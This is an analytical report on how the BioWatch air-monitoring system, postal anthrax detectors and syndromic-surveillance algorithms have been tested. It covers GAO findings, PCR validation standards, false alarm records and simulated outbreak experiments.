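One of DHS's two other sources of evidence was an outdoor demonstration in which the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, released a simulant for one of the agents and the BioWatch equipment detected it. This showed that the technology can work in open air, but not how well, because the team neither varied the simulant's concentration systematically nor measured it independently. The laboratory also had to use a different PCR test from the one it uses for the real agent. An outdoor-testing specialist who advised GAO criticised the equipment that released the simulant, the instruments that measured it and the decision to test in very light wind.

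BioWatch laboratories also undergo routine quality checks. They receive filters that carry material from real city air and a fixed amount of killed agent, and they must report the agent. The city air material includes the pollutants that the Dugway chamber lacked. Because the amount of agent is always the same, the checks can show that a laboratory is performing worse than before, but they cannot determine the limit of detection. They also don't test the collector, because the agent is added directly to the filter.

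### How much a laboratory can prove about PCR

DHS also asked for advice on standards for the PCR tests. In response, *BioWatch PCR Assays* (2015), by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, concluded that no laboratory could practically show with 95% confidence that a test errs less than once in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 error-free runs, spread over many strains, pollutants and filter conditions.

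The committee suggested a more modest standard. To establish a limit of detection, a laboratory should test 60 samples at a given concentration and accept that concentration if at least 58 are positive. A test that detects 90% of such samples would pass about one time in 20, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is above 90%. The standard is fairly strict, because even a test with a true rate of 95% would pass only about 42% of the time.

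The committee endorsed running a test 20 times against each strain or near-neighbour, and 20 more times if one result is unexpected. A laboratory accepts the test if 20 out of 20 results, or 39 out of 40, are correct. This is weak evidence, because a test that wrongly reacted to a near-neighbour 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving 20 correct negatives. The committee therefore wanted DHS to keep estimating error rates from the daily work of the city laboratories. It also recommended using computers to compare each test's DNA targets with newly published genomes at least once a year, and warned that some agents may have no unique target.

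The study dealt mainly with PCR, but the committee stressed that even a perfect PCR test fails if the steps before it go wrong. The committee wanted a standard for the whole process, from collection to data analysis, and tests on used BioWatch filters to show laboratories how city air changes the limit of detection. Staff in the city laboratories told the committee that they could not see all the performance data they wanted, which it considered a bigger problem than any technical shortcoming because those staff advise on what to do about a positive result.

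### Simulating a whole network

An array's sensitivity depends on detector placement and wind as well as on the detectors themselves, so even a perfect measurement of one detector would not establish it. DHS estimated it with computer models from several national laboratories, mainly Sandia. *An End-to-End Approach to Developing Biological and Chemical Detector Requirements*, by Teclemariam, Purvis and colleagues, explains Sandia's method for a building.

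Modellers start with a library of hypothetical attacks, which can number in the hundreds of thousands and vary in the place and size of the release, the weather, the ventilation and the position of doors. For each attack, they simulate the airflow, the movements of people and the number who fall ill, then estimate how many of those casualties a response would prevent if it began at various times. Next, a program tries different detector positions until it finds the arrangement that prevents the most casualties on average. Finally, the modellers change the sensitivity and number of detectors to see how the result changes.

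The method can help officials choose which detectors to buy. A few very sensitive detectors may perform as well as many cheaper, less sensitive ones, and beyond a certain point extra sensitivity adds almost nothing. In one illustration by Teclemariam and colleagues, the benefit levels off once a network of three detectors prevents about 90% of casualties. But the program chooses detector locations that do well against a library of attacks, then scores the network against the same library, so the score is close to a best case. A real network would probably do worse, since officials are limited in where they can put collectors.

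Sandia's trade-space studies for BioWatch extended this approach to hypothetical outdoor, indoor and subway networks. According to GAO, Sandia tried a range of possible sensitivities instead of using the results of the four key tests, and assumed optimal collector positions instead of using the real ones. Sandia drew no conclusion about the network that DHS runs.

DHS used a separate set of models to help choose sites for its collectors. These models included a measured sensitivity, but it came from a 2004 test of one agent. In an internal 2013 analysis, DHS noted differences between the tested system and the current one.

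### Fraction of population protected

DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch can detect catastrophic attacks, which they define as those that cause 10,000 casualties, meaning people who fall ill. The natural way to check this is to simulate many attacks above that size and find the share that the network detects. Sandia has occasionally calculated this probability of detection, but the BioWatch programme prefers the fraction of population protected, or Fp. Fp is roughly the share of simulated attacks that a network detects, with more weight given to attacks that infect more people.

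The two can differ. In an invented example, modellers simulate 100 attacks of three sizes and weight each attack by the number of people infected.

| | Network A detects | Network B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks that each infect 100,000 people | 10 | 8 |
| 20 attacks that each infect 15,000 people | 8 | 20 |
| 70 attacks that each infect 1,000 people | 7 | 27 |
| Fraction of population protected | 82% | 82% |
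| Share of attacks above 10,000 casualties detected | 60% | 93% |

Both networks have an Fp of 82%, but network A misses 12 of the 30 catastrophic attacks and network B misses two. Officials who know only the Fp cannot tell which kind of network they have.

DHS told GAO that it uses Fp because BioWatch has a public health mission, and a measure that gives more weight to larger attacks reflects that mission. The argument has some force, since network A catches all of the very largest attacks. Sandia officials also said that Fp suits certain purposes. GAO objected more narrowly that DHS had stated its objective as a number of casualties, and Fp does not measure how often the network would meet that objective.

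Uncertainty about infectious doses affects both measures. For anthrax, even the best estimates of the infectious dose come from non-human primates. Sandia used a range of values for many of its assumptions but a single value, supplied by DHS, for each agent's infectious dose. If a value is wrong, the modellers misjudge which releases would cause 10,000 casualties and could overstate or understate the network's ability to detect them.

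### The missing requirements

Engineers normally connect tests to objectives through performance requirements. An agency first decides what a system must achieve, for instance detecting a stated share of attacks above a stated size. Engineers then use models to estimate what limit of detection each detector needs, and test whether the detectors reach it. In the 12 years after it launched BioWatch, DHS set no such requirements, although it had measured a limit of detection.

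DHS officials told GAO that the models filled this gap. GAO could find no study that used the current test results, allowed for their uncertainty and calculated the chance that BioWatch would detect an attack with 10,000 casualties. DHS had not done such an analysis itself. BioWatch might still detect such an attack, but DHS had no sound basis for saying that it would, or for judging whether an upgrade was worth the money.

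GAO recommended that DHS make no upgrades until it had set requirements, tested the system against them and published a full account of the uncertainties for decision makers. DHS formally agreed but disputed much of the reasoning. It replied that its completed tests already supplied baseline requirements, its models already included test results, and Fp linked the two. It said it understood the uncertainties well enough and promised to gather them into one document by the end of April 2016.

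GAO was not persuaded, because a baseline taken from the system's own results can show whether a later version is better but not whether either version is good enough. Programme officials had also told GAO that no analysis combined the best test results with the models, and had declined to explain how a given value of Fp would show which attacks the system could detect. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, although it credited DHS with workshops, further laboratory assessments and a more cautious approach to buying technology.

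### Generation-3, the automated successor

While running the manual system, DHS was trying to replace it with Generation-3, the "laboratory in a box" mentioned earlier. An early version had crashed repeatedly during a trial in New York in 2008. DHS invited bids that year and chose two of the five companies that responded. Testing ran from May 2010 to June 2011, starting with separate parts and ending with complete machines in a city. One candidate failed to meet requirements and dropped out before the later stages.

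The remaining machine did not meet DHS's sensitivity requirement. DHS had based the requirement on what its experts thought PCR could achieve, without calculating what the mission needed. It then commissioned a Sandia-led modelling study, from which officials concluded that they could relax the requirement without much harm to public health. They reasoned that a faster detector could be less sensitive than the current system and still protect as many people. GAO objected that this did not solve the problem, because DHS had never tied the current system's sensitivity to an objective either. DHS disagreed and said it had based the change on the number of casualties prevented.

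The tests were too few to show whether the detectors met DHS's original requirement, a false positive rate of one in ten million. DHS ran 20 tests per agent on the PCR component and 15 per agent at Dugway, and concluded that pollutants did not raise the false positive rate. Fifteen runs without a false positive would rule out only a rate above about 18%. DHS officials told GAO that nobody could verify the required rate by experiment, and that a national security need could outweigh this limitation. GAO answered that DHS should in that case choose a different measure or drop the requirement.

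Pollution caused the most visible failures. Dugway had tested for interference by adding liquid washed from used BioWatch filters to its samples, and found too little to matter. But DHS had pooled the washes from different places, which diluted the dirt from any one kind of site, and Dugway's researchers did not know which sites the filters came from. In the final trial, in Chicago, machines on underground subway platforms malfunctioned more often than others. Testers blamed metallic dust from train brakes, and blamed traffic emissions for other faults near a highway. Some machines also failed to detect the known samples they carried for self-checks.

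The machine's parts had seemed ready, since an independent review had rated all but one of its critical elements at level 7 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity. GAO thought DHS could have found the dust problem sooner by testing realistic amounts of each pollutant separately. DHS said it had planned stricter tests for the next phase, but it cancelled the purchase in April 2014 before reaching that phase.

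### What automation would have cost

In 2007 a DHS official told Congress that Generation-3 would probably be four times cheaper to operate than the existing system. Five years later the Los Angeles Times, in *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*, reported GAO's finding that it would cost about four times more, totaling $3.1 billion over its first five years.

The 2015 audit by GAO gave a much smaller difference, for a hypothetical automated system with coverage comparable to that of the current network.

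| System | Test cycles a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current manual system | 1 | $85 million |
| Manual system run more often | 3 | $205 million |
| Automated system | 6 to 8 | $96 million |

DHS compared the automated system with a manual system run three times a day, and by that comparison automation would save $109 million. In most places, however, the manual system runs once a day, and automation would cost $11 million more than that. It would also produce six to eight times as many results, so the cost of each daily cycle would fall from $85 million to between $12 million and $16 million.

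GAO derived its $85 million figure for one manual cycle a day by taking DHS's figure for three cycles, dividing the operating costs by three and leaving the other costs unchanged. This implies about $25 million in fixed costs and $60 million for each daily cycle. An automated system at $96 million would therefore be cheaper if DHS wanted more than about 1.2 manual cycles a day. However, the $96 million excludes the price of the machines, and DHS officials said their projections also excluded the local staff who would have to review results around the clock. Whether more frequent testing is worth the money depends on how quickly a city could act on the results.

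### Tests since 2015

DHS next tried a smaller upgrade of BioWatch, the Biodetection Technology Enhancements programme. In 2018 it ran simulants through a complete prototype, from air collection to a positive PCR result, and ended the programme, judging it neither technically feasible nor affordable. GAO regarded this as progress because DHS had tested a whole system early and stopped before buying it. DHS then moved to BD21, a planned replacement for BioWatch, and also pushed back the decision dates for that programme.

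Meanwhile, the Army was acquiring the chamber that earlier testers had lacked. KSL's *Unique biological weapons testing chamber debuts at Dugway* describes a $39 million facility that can hold two refrigerator-sized military detectors side by side. Operators can control the humidity, temperature, airspeed and particle size, and can add smoke. Military Times' *New system helps U.S. step up defense vs. biological warfare* (2015) reported that the chamber would start work within weeks of its opening that February, but GAO still listed it as under construction in October. With the chamber, Dugway could in principle expose a complete BioWatch collector to live agents, but GAO's later account of DHS's efforts mentions no such test.

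The published live-agent work since then concerns a military detector, the Joint Biological Tactical Detection System, which fits in a backpack and also uses PCR. *BTD Begins Testing with Live Bio-agent* (Vogel, 2021) reports that staff placed three of the devices in a sealed chamber at Dugway in May 2021, for the site's first tests with live agents since 2015. After an alarm, an operator still has to send a sample to a laboratory to confirm the result.

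DOT&E's *Joint Biological Tactical Detection System*, one of a series of updates from the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that devices of the same design differed in sensitivity because some of their internal pumps had degraded. A chamber test of one new machine would not reveal this fault, so the Dugway figures may not hold for the roughly 600 BioWatch collectors that run every day. The identification step worked acceptably for most targets, but DOT&E wrote in another update that the system still had to overcome "major challenges" in detecting and identifying airborne agents.

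The programme moved to the production phase in August 2023, after an assessment based partly on the live-agent tests. By autumn 2025 it had finished its development tests, apart from some modelling, and a trial with military users was due by the end of that year. DOT&E planned to report the results in a classified document in spring 2026, so the public may never learn how sensitive the detector is.

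## The field record of air monitoring in cities and mail facilities

Chamber tests and computer models did not establish how often BioWatch would detect an attack. Its daily operation since 2003 has shown how often it raises an alarm when there has been no attack, and what triggers those alarms. Detectors in mail facilities have a record that looks much better, and comparing the two helps explain what makes an air monitor trustworthy.

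### One filter, from collection to declaration

If a worker changes a collector's filter at 8 a.m. each day and bacteria land on it at 9 a.m., they stay there for 23 hours before the worker collects it. Transport to the laboratory can take 4 hours and analysis 8, so the result may arrive 35 hours after the bacteria landed. If they had landed at 7 a.m. the next day, the result would arrive within 13 hours. For a random arrival time, the average delay is about a day when transport and analysis take the full 12 hours. The filter does not record when the bacteria landed, so after a positive result officials have to reconstruct the wind and crowds for a whole day.

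The laboratory then runs two rounds of PCR, one for screening and one for verification. According to GAO, one verified positive from a single collector is enough for a BAR, and laboratory staff do not first have to find out whether the organism is alive.

### Where the 149 alarms came from

GAO found that all 149 BARs from 2003 through 2014 came from the tests for two kinds of bacteria. *Francisella tularensis* causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever, and *Brucella* causes brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. Most of the alarms came from the *Francisella* tests, and scientists attribute these to a harmless close relative that lives naturally in the environment.

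BioWatch's average error rate of about 6 per 100,000 tests combines two targets that had a serious false alarm problem with others that had no visible one. The tests for the other agents, including anthrax, produced no BARs in 12 years. By the rule of three, zero BARs in about 2.6 million filters puts the false alarm rate for each of those agents below roughly one in a million. Even if the early network had been only half as large, the limit would be about two in a million.

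The number of alarms also varied widely from year to year. The worst year, 2007, had 31, against an annual average of 12.4. If alarms had arrived independently at a steady rate, a year with 31 or more would have about one chance in 150,000, so something other than luck made some years worse than others. Weather, dust, the local abundance of a near-neighbour and changes in laboratory practice are all plausible causes, but GAO did not explain the variation.

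### The corrections

DHS changed the tests four times. The first change had nothing to do with false alarms, although it probably reduced them.

| Date | Change | Expected effect on alarms |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | DHS stopped testing for *Brucella* after CDC moved it to a lower threat category | No more *Brucella* alarms |
| August 2011 | Stricter cycle cutoff | Fewer positives from faint or imperfect matches |
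| November 2011 to December 2012 | New screening tests from a Defense Department programme, for different stretches of DNA | Fewer organisms carry all the stretches needed for a BAR |
| December 2012 | Extra verification tests that separate disease-causing *Francisella* from its harmless relatives | Near-neighbours fail at the second step |

The cutoff is the least selective of these tools. Lowering the limit by three cycles raises the amount of DNA a filter must carry to count as positive about eightfold. Near-neighbour DNA that matches the test imperfectly is copied slowly and tends to become measurable late, so a stricter cutoff excludes much of it, but also excludes small traces of the real agent. DHS thus moved along the ROC curve to fewer false alarms and lower sensitivity.

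The new tests identified DNA more specifically instead of requiring more of it. Until late 2011, BioWatch used tests from CDC's Laboratory Response Network for both screening and verification. Screening with tests from a different developer, aimed at different stretches of DNA, makes it less likely that one harmless organism will trigger both steps. The extra *Francisella* tests address the known cause directly. A near-neighbour can still trigger the screening test and take up a few hours of laboratory work, but it should not produce a BAR. Such changes can move the whole ROC curve by removing false alarms without raising the amount of real agent needed for detection, though every added test reduces sensitivity somewhat.

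No BARs followed in 2013 or 2014. GAO said the drop was consistent with better specificity but, because earlier counts had also swung, did not attribute it to the corrections alone. DHS made three of the four changes within 17 months, so the yearly counts cannot separate their effects. Because alarms clustered, two years without any are also weaker evidence that the changes worked than they would be if alarms arrived at a steady rate.

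A network that had become less sensitive would also have produced fewer BARs. The laboratories' routine checks with spiked filters would reveal a large loss of sensitivity but could miss a modest one. Running the old and new tests side by side on the same filters, some spiked with small amounts, would have largely settled whether this happened. The *Francisella* tests probably removed a real and well-understood source of false alarms, but nobody seems to have published how much the package reduced sensitivity.

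### The dispute over "false positives"

DHS officials publicly denied that the 149 alarms were false positives. They argued that the system had detected something in the environment, even if it turned out to be harmless, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (November 2015). CDC scientists and other experts whom GAO consulted did use the term "false positives". Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said of BioWatch, "You can't claim it works," and told the newspaper that authorities need to know that an alarm is "not crying wolf".

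DHS had a point about some detections, because a natural trace of a threat agent is a correct laboratory result even though it is a false alarm for a health department. But this defence does not cover most of the alarms. In the *Francisella* cases, the evidence points to a different organism that shares some of the agent's DNA. The verification step was meant to tell the two apart, and it failed. DHS's own correction in December 2012 makes sense only if the earlier tests had confused them. Those alarms were false by both the laboratory's and the health department's standards, unless finding any matching stretch of DNA counts as success.

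How false positives are defined matters to anyone buying a detector, because a supplier could truthfully report very few by the laboratory's definition for a device that repeatedly sends city officials into emergency meetings. The newspaper lists alarms that threatened to disrupt a Super Bowl, a party convention and baseball playoffs. Officials decided to disregard each alarm. In DHS's reply to GAO, the official Jim Crumpacker wrote that some uncertainty is inherent in any complex technical system. That is true, but it is a reason to publish the error rates under both definitions.

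### The record since 2014

The main federal reviews give no count of BARs after 2014. GAO's 2021 review of BioWatch's planned replacement still cited the alarms of 2003 to 2014, and a DHS audit that year gave no figures. So it is unknown whether the lull in alarms in 2013 and 2014 lasted, and the claim that BioWatch has solved its false alarm problem rests on two years of data.

The DHS Office of Inspector General reported in *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) that BioWatch collectors failed to deliver 906 samples because of power loss in 2018 and 2019, excluding the first 12 weeks of 2019. The losses affected 34 of the 35 participating jurisdictions. The auditors argued that missing even one hour or day of collection puts the country at risk.

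The share of samples lost to power failures was smaller than the share of jurisdictions affected. About 600 collectors running every day for the 645 days in question should have produced some 387,000 samples, of which about one in 430 was lost. Other faults may have caused additional losses, but a network that runs 99.8% of the time loses very little sensitivity from downtime. Sensitivity depends far more on the probability that an attack reaches a working collector and leaves enough material on the filter to detect.

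Two other findings bear more directly on missed signals. BioWatch covered 22 states, and DHS had not reassessed where it was needed since 2003. Its list of target agents also did not match DHS's 2017 threat assessment. Programme officials said they needed a newer assessment before changing the list. DHS accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations and promised that Los Alamos National Laboratory would complete a new risk study by September 2021.

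The auditors also reviewed the full-scale exercises that dedicated BioWatch staff ran with the jurisdictions from 2015 through 2018. These exercises found laboratories without backup staff, and people who did not know about the meetings to declare a BAR that they should have attended. In December 2018 the programme moved to DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office, whose leaders left the exercises to the jurisdictions. If BARs had become rare by then, exercises were the only way left for cities to rehearse the first hours of a response, which they had previously done on real BARs when false alarms were common.

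### BD21 and its anomaly detectors

In 2019, DHS began its third attempt at a better system, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21). It aimed to cut detection time from 12–36 hours to 4–9 hours, with most of the time saved in the first step. Instead of waiting up to 24 hours for a filter, the system would monitor the air continuously with sensors, and software would trigger sampling when something looked unusual. First responders would then test the sample on the spot and send it to a laboratory for confirmation.

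The sensors were the weak point, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021). The common type passes particles through a beam of ultraviolet light and counts those that glow in certain wavelengths, as biological material tends to do. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can glow in the same range. DHS had already tried such sensors as simple triggers in the Biodetection Technology Enhancement programme, which it cancelled partly because of their high rate of false alarms. Defence and DHS officials told GAO that the sensors had not matured since.

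BD21 kept the sensors but was to replace the manufacturer's built-in rule with a machine learning algorithm that would learn what normal air looks like at each place and flag departures from it. The algorithm would combine several kinds of sensor with weather data, and later versions would compare readings from several places at once. In principle this addresses the right problem, because a cloud of pollen on a windy April afternoon is unusual by a fixed rule but normal for that site and season.

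To train the algorithm, the programme collected outdoor background readings in 12 jurisdictions during 2019. Researchers then added simulated releases to part of the real data to give the software labelled examples of normal air and of air containing a threat. They set some of the data aside for testing. Indoor collection began at two sites in November 2020. Staff at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory preferred to have experts examine the sensor data rather than an automated process, for example to exclude readings taken during equipment maintenance.

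This design can measure false alarms fairly well because the background is real, but it measures sensitivity less well because the algorithm is both trained and tested on simulated releases. Chamber tests were to follow. GAO also wanted a direct comparison of false alarm rates between the old rule and the new algorithm, on the same devices in the same place, and the programme said it intended to make one. At the time of the review, nobody had used such an algorithm to find a biological release in a civilian city.

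Continuous monitoring also creates more chances for error. If 600 sensors each made one decision an hour, they would make about 5.3 million decisions a year, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce more than 500 false alerts, compared with an average of 12 BARs. Every alert would send a crew to a site. DHS hoped that on-site testing would clear most alerts quickly, but the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which assessed the earlier programme, had found such testing impractical. Preparing a sample in the field is difficult and can introduce dust, and serious measures such as handing out medicine would still have to wait for laboratory results. In 2019 workshops, public health officials and first responders worried that results would depend on the skill of whoever ran the test.

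In a November 2020 draft analysis of the options, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, found that every option had a positive return on investment if the algorithm worked, but the algorithm existed only as a limited prototype. An outdoor system would need to keep collecting filters continuously to match BioWatch's chance of detection. The institute also saw a risk that false alerts would make alert-driven collection unacceptable to the cities that had to respond. The prospects were better indoors, and the programme office decided to start there and keep the daily filter for the time being. The first version of BD21 would therefore have been BioWatch with an extra layer of sensors, and savings on laboratory work would have come only later, if at all.

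In March 2021 officials said that BD21, a planned replacement for BioWatch, would not be ready before fiscal year 2025 (Defense Daily, *At Least FY ’25 Before Next-Generation Biodetection System Fielded, DHS Says*). In June DHS's under secretary for management put the programme on hold until the department had assessed its capabilities, as Defense Daily reported from a Senate hearing (*DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*). That October the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published a report that included a fictional anthrax attack on crowded stadiums, in which BD21 equipment returns no data. The commission judged that BioWatch had failed and that its replacements, including BD21, had failed or were failing, and it wanted the government to start on a new approach (Defense Daily, *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends*).

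DHS had learned from Generation-3 to call a hold before committing to buy anything. But because of the hold, the most ambitious plan to put machine learning into American air monitoring produced no field record, and how often its algorithm would have raised false alarms in a city remains unknown.

### BioWatch in 2026

BioWatch is still running, and DHS's 2026 fact sheet and funding notice describe essentially the same system as in 2005. No replacement was in service by the end of fiscal year 2025.

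On 11 November 2026 the New York Times published "25 Years After the Anthrax Attacks, America Remains Vulnerable", which described US biothreat detection technology as inefficient and outdated. The article claimed that BioWatch had "never been significantly updated", that officials had cancelled faster and more precise detectors for lack of funding, and that promising private technology was going unused.

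Mauroni (2026), a specialist in defence against weapons of mass destruction, replied five days later in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* He called the headline click-bait and objected to judging the country's preparedness by its aerosol detectors. He thinks that national laboratories threw BioWatch together from immature technology, and that DHS lacked the ability to test the improved versions that companies offered. In his account, DHS never persuaded Congress to pay for something better, and Congress at times held it back. He says nobody wanted to close the programme either, because they might be blamed if an attack came that it could have identified.

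The record supports parts of both accounts. The collectors and the daily cycle have changed little, but the tests changed substantially in 2011 and 2012, which probably improved reliability more than a new machine would have. Lack of funding does not adequately explain why the replacements failed. With both Generation-3 and the upgrade that followed it, money mattered mainly because the equipment did not perform well enough to justify the cost. Mauroni's explanation for BioWatch's survival is harder to check, but it fits a programme whose benefit nobody can measure and whose closure would carry an obvious political risk.

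DHS's research arm now ranks biosurveillance among its top three priorities. Wilkinson reports that its leaders promised large investments, more test sites and new staff at an event in September 2026. They also described a test installation where about 16 detection technologies run side by side, the kind of comparison that earlier programmes made too late. David Alexander, a senior science adviser, told the audience that no single technology would solve the problem. The announcements concern research, and Wilkinson reports no decision about the future of BioWatch.

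### Anthrax detectors in the mail

Two of the five people who died in the 2001 anthrax attacks worked at a Washington mail-sorting plant, and machines had squeezed spores out of sealed envelopes. In the following years, the Postal Service installed its Biohazard Detection System in its large sorting plants. The equipment draws air from directly above the machines that handle incoming letters, washes the particles into liquid, and moves the liquid into a sealed cartridge that automatically runs PCR for anthrax. It repeats this throughout a shift. A positive result stops work and clears the building while a public health laboratory checks the sample.

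The Postal Service programme reports millions of tests with no false positive. By the rule of three, three million tests without a false positive would put the false alarm rate below one in a million. That is far better than BioWatch's overall rate of about 57 per million, but about the same as the upper limit for BioWatch's anthrax test. On this evidence, much of the Postal Service's advantage in false alarms comes from its choice of target. Like BioWatch, the postal system has had no known attack to detect, so its record can't be used to judge sensitivity.

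In March 2005, workers took routine samples at the Pentagon's mail-handling facility and sent them to a contract laboratory. Several days later, the Pentagon learned that a sample had tested positive for anthrax. An alarm went off at another Defense Department mailroom nearby at about the same time, and together the two events looked like an attack. Officials closed buildings and offered antibiotics to roughly 900 people. Further samples from the buildings were negative, nobody fell ill, and the leading explanation for the first result was contamination at the contract laboratory.

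This system also tested for a single target, anthrax, in a small area close to the mail, and it still produced a costly false alarm. Unlike in the postal system, people carried the samples to a laboratory and handled them there, where stray DNA or spores could contaminate them, and the result came too late to protect anyone who had already touched the mail. The second alarm shows that two signals are not strong evidence just because they coincide, since each had its own harmless cause.

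### Why a narrow target near the source does better

Some of the difference comes from the number of targets, because each one adds its own false alarms. A target whose relatives are common in soil and water can cause more false alarms than all the others combined, as *Francisella* did. A detector with one well-chosen target avoids these additional alarms.

Distance affects how strict the threshold can be. Air dilutes a release as it spreads, so a distant detector has to respond to fainter traces, which makes it pick up more background. If a detector beside the source received 1,000 times as much material as one across the city, PCR would register it about ten cycles earlier. The nearby detector could then use a much stricter cutoff to limit false alarms with little loss of sensitivity. At the distant detector, the same cutoff would also reduce false alarms but could miss the release.

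Background air also affects how well a detector works. The air above a mail-sorting machine is dusty, but the dust varies little from day to day, so engineers can test a device against it in advance. BioWatch's collectors are exposed to a wider mix, including pollen and exhaust. Indoor air is not always clean, as Generation-3's trouble on subway platforms showed. A narrow range of conditions helps because testers can reproduce it.

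A positive result near the source is also easier to act on. It points to one building, one shift and a limited batch of mail, so managers can stop the machines and treat a few hundred people if the result holds up. A false alarm does less harm than it would in a city, and a true one helps sooner. The chance of an attack at a given place is arguably higher too, since someone has already used the mail for one, although one precedent is weak evidence.

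Postal detectors protect only one route against one agent. The Postal Service could justify them because the 2001 letters had shown which route and which agent to worry about. Planners for a whole city have no such precedent, so BioWatch's designers chose broader coverage and accepted a harder detection problem. The 2020 analysis for BD21 nevertheless pointed towards the narrower approach, because it found that alert-driven collection was most promising inside buildings, where larger attacks are easier to detect.

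## Experiments with outbreaks planted in real health data

Software that monitors hospital visits is much easier to test than a network of air samplers, because its only input is a list of counts. Researchers can add invented patients to real counts from past years and check whether, and how soon, an algorithm raises an alarm. These experiments provide the sensitivity figures that air monitoring lacks, but only for the outbreaks that researchers thought to invent.

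### How researchers plant an outbreak

*Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations* (Mandl, Reis and Cassa, 2004) describes how to run these experiments. A researcher first runs the detection algorithm on real visit counts with nothing added. Every alarm in this run counts as false, so the researcher can adjust the threshold until false alarms come at a chosen rate, such as once a month. The researcher then chooses an outbreak's size, length and shape. For example, ten extra visits on each of five days make a flat outbreak, and 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 extra visits on successive days make an exponential one. The researcher adds these visits to the real counts, runs the algorithm again at the same threshold and notes whether and when it raises an alarm.

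Planting the same outbreak in the data at different start dates tests how well an algorithm detects it on weekends, in summer and during flu season. Holding the false alarm rate constant makes comparisons between algorithms fair, since any algorithm will catch more outbreaks at a lower alarm threshold.

Researchers need simulated outbreaks because real attacks are too rare to learn from, as the CDC framework recognised. The two best-known anthrax releases, a 1979 leak from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and the American letters of 2001, left no data in the form that surveillance software uses. Natural outbreaks are more common, but someone has to judge what counts as one. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 evaluations and found that only 27% used any simulated data. The most common approach was to have experts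 decide which events had been real outbreaks. Watkins and colleagues recommended combining several approaches.

The method assumes that the real counts contain no outbreaks of their own. Mandl and colleagues consider this almost certainly true for terrorism but not for natural infections. If an unrecorded outbreak in the old data sets off an alarm, the researcher counts that alarm as false.

### How the algorithms work

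The algorithms compare an observed count with an expected one and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. They differ mainly in how they calculate the expected count.

Control charts, which factories also use to spot faults in production, are the simplest. CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) has three, and Noufaly, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection*, give their definitions:

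- C1 takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean.
- C2 does the same but leaves a gap of two days between the seven-day baseline and today, so that the first days of an outbreak do not raise the baseline.
- C3 adds up the amounts by which the C2 score exceeded 1 on each of the last three days, and raises an alarm if the total is above 2.

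Suppose a county had 38, 42, 40, 35, 45, 41 and 39 fever visits over the past week. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation about 3.2, so C1 would raise an alarm at 50 visits. An outbreak then begins slowly, with 46, 48 and 50 visits on the next three days. For simplicity, the C2 baseline in this table stays the same throughout.

| Day of outbreak | Visits | C1 score (alarm above 3) | C2 score (alarm above 3) | C3 score (alarm above 2) |
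|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 48 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.4, alarm |
| 3 | 50 | 1.8 | 3.2, alarm | 4.6 |

C1 never raises an alarm, because each day of the outbreak enters its baseline and makes the next day look more normal.

A department can start using these rules after about ten days of data, but a seven-day baseline is imprecise. If counts followed a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, they would pass the C1 limit about once in 740 days. Because C1 estimates both from seven counts, it would raise a false alarm about once in 65 days. Weekly patterns also cause errors. If Mondays are always busy, they set off more alarms than other days and inflate the standard deviation, which can hide an outbreak later in the week.

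An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) blends each day's count *X* into a running average *Y*:

*Y* today = *w* × *X* today + (1 − *w*) × *Y* yesterday

With a weight *w* of 0.4, today's count makes up 40% of the average, yesterday's 24% and the previous day's 14%. If days vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is √(*w* / (2 − *w*)) times that of the raw counts, or half at this weight. A lasting rise therefore stands out more clearly, while a one-day spike stands out less. With a weight of 0.9, the average stays close to today's count and is better for detecting sudden spikes.

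Regression models estimate the expected count from several years of data, with separate terms for the weekday, the month, holidays and any long-term trend. If the model predicts 40 visits on a particular Tuesday in March, and visits follow a Poisson distribution, as independent random events would, the chance of 56 or more is about 1%. Real counts usually vary more, so researchers often set the alarm threshold from past counts instead.

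Spatial scan statistics look for clusters by drawing circles of many sizes around many points on a map and comparing the cases in each circle with the number expected there. Suppose a city normally has 100 fever visits a day, 5 of them from one district, and today that district has 12. The city's total of 107 looks ordinary, but 12 or more visits would come from that district by chance only about once in 180 days. With hundreds of circles, some will look unusual every day. The software therefore reshuffles the cases at random many times and raises an alarm only if the strongest real cluster is stronger than the strongest cluster in nearly every reshuffle.

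### Size against background

One of the first large tests used almost ten years of records from the emergency department of Children's Hospital Boston. In *Time series modeling for syndromic surveillance* (2003), Reis and Mandl modeled total daily visits, which averaged 137, using weekday and seasonal patterns, then added a component that adjusts each forecast for recent errors. The forecasts were off by about 13 visits on average. They planted 233 seven-day outbreaks in these records, 15 days apart, and set the alarm threshold for a specificity of 97%, or about one false alarm a month.

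| Extra visits a day | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 20 | 94% |
| 25 | 99% |
| 30 | 100% |

The lower rows are more impressive than the upper ones. At 97% specificity, if false alarms fell at random, about 19% of seven-day periods would contain one even without an outbreak. Such an alarm during a planted outbreak counts as a detection, so roughly half of the 36% may be luck. The simulation also included the eight years on which Reis and Mandl had trained the model. This probably inflated the results only slightly, since the forecasts were nearly as good on the last two years, which they had held back from training.

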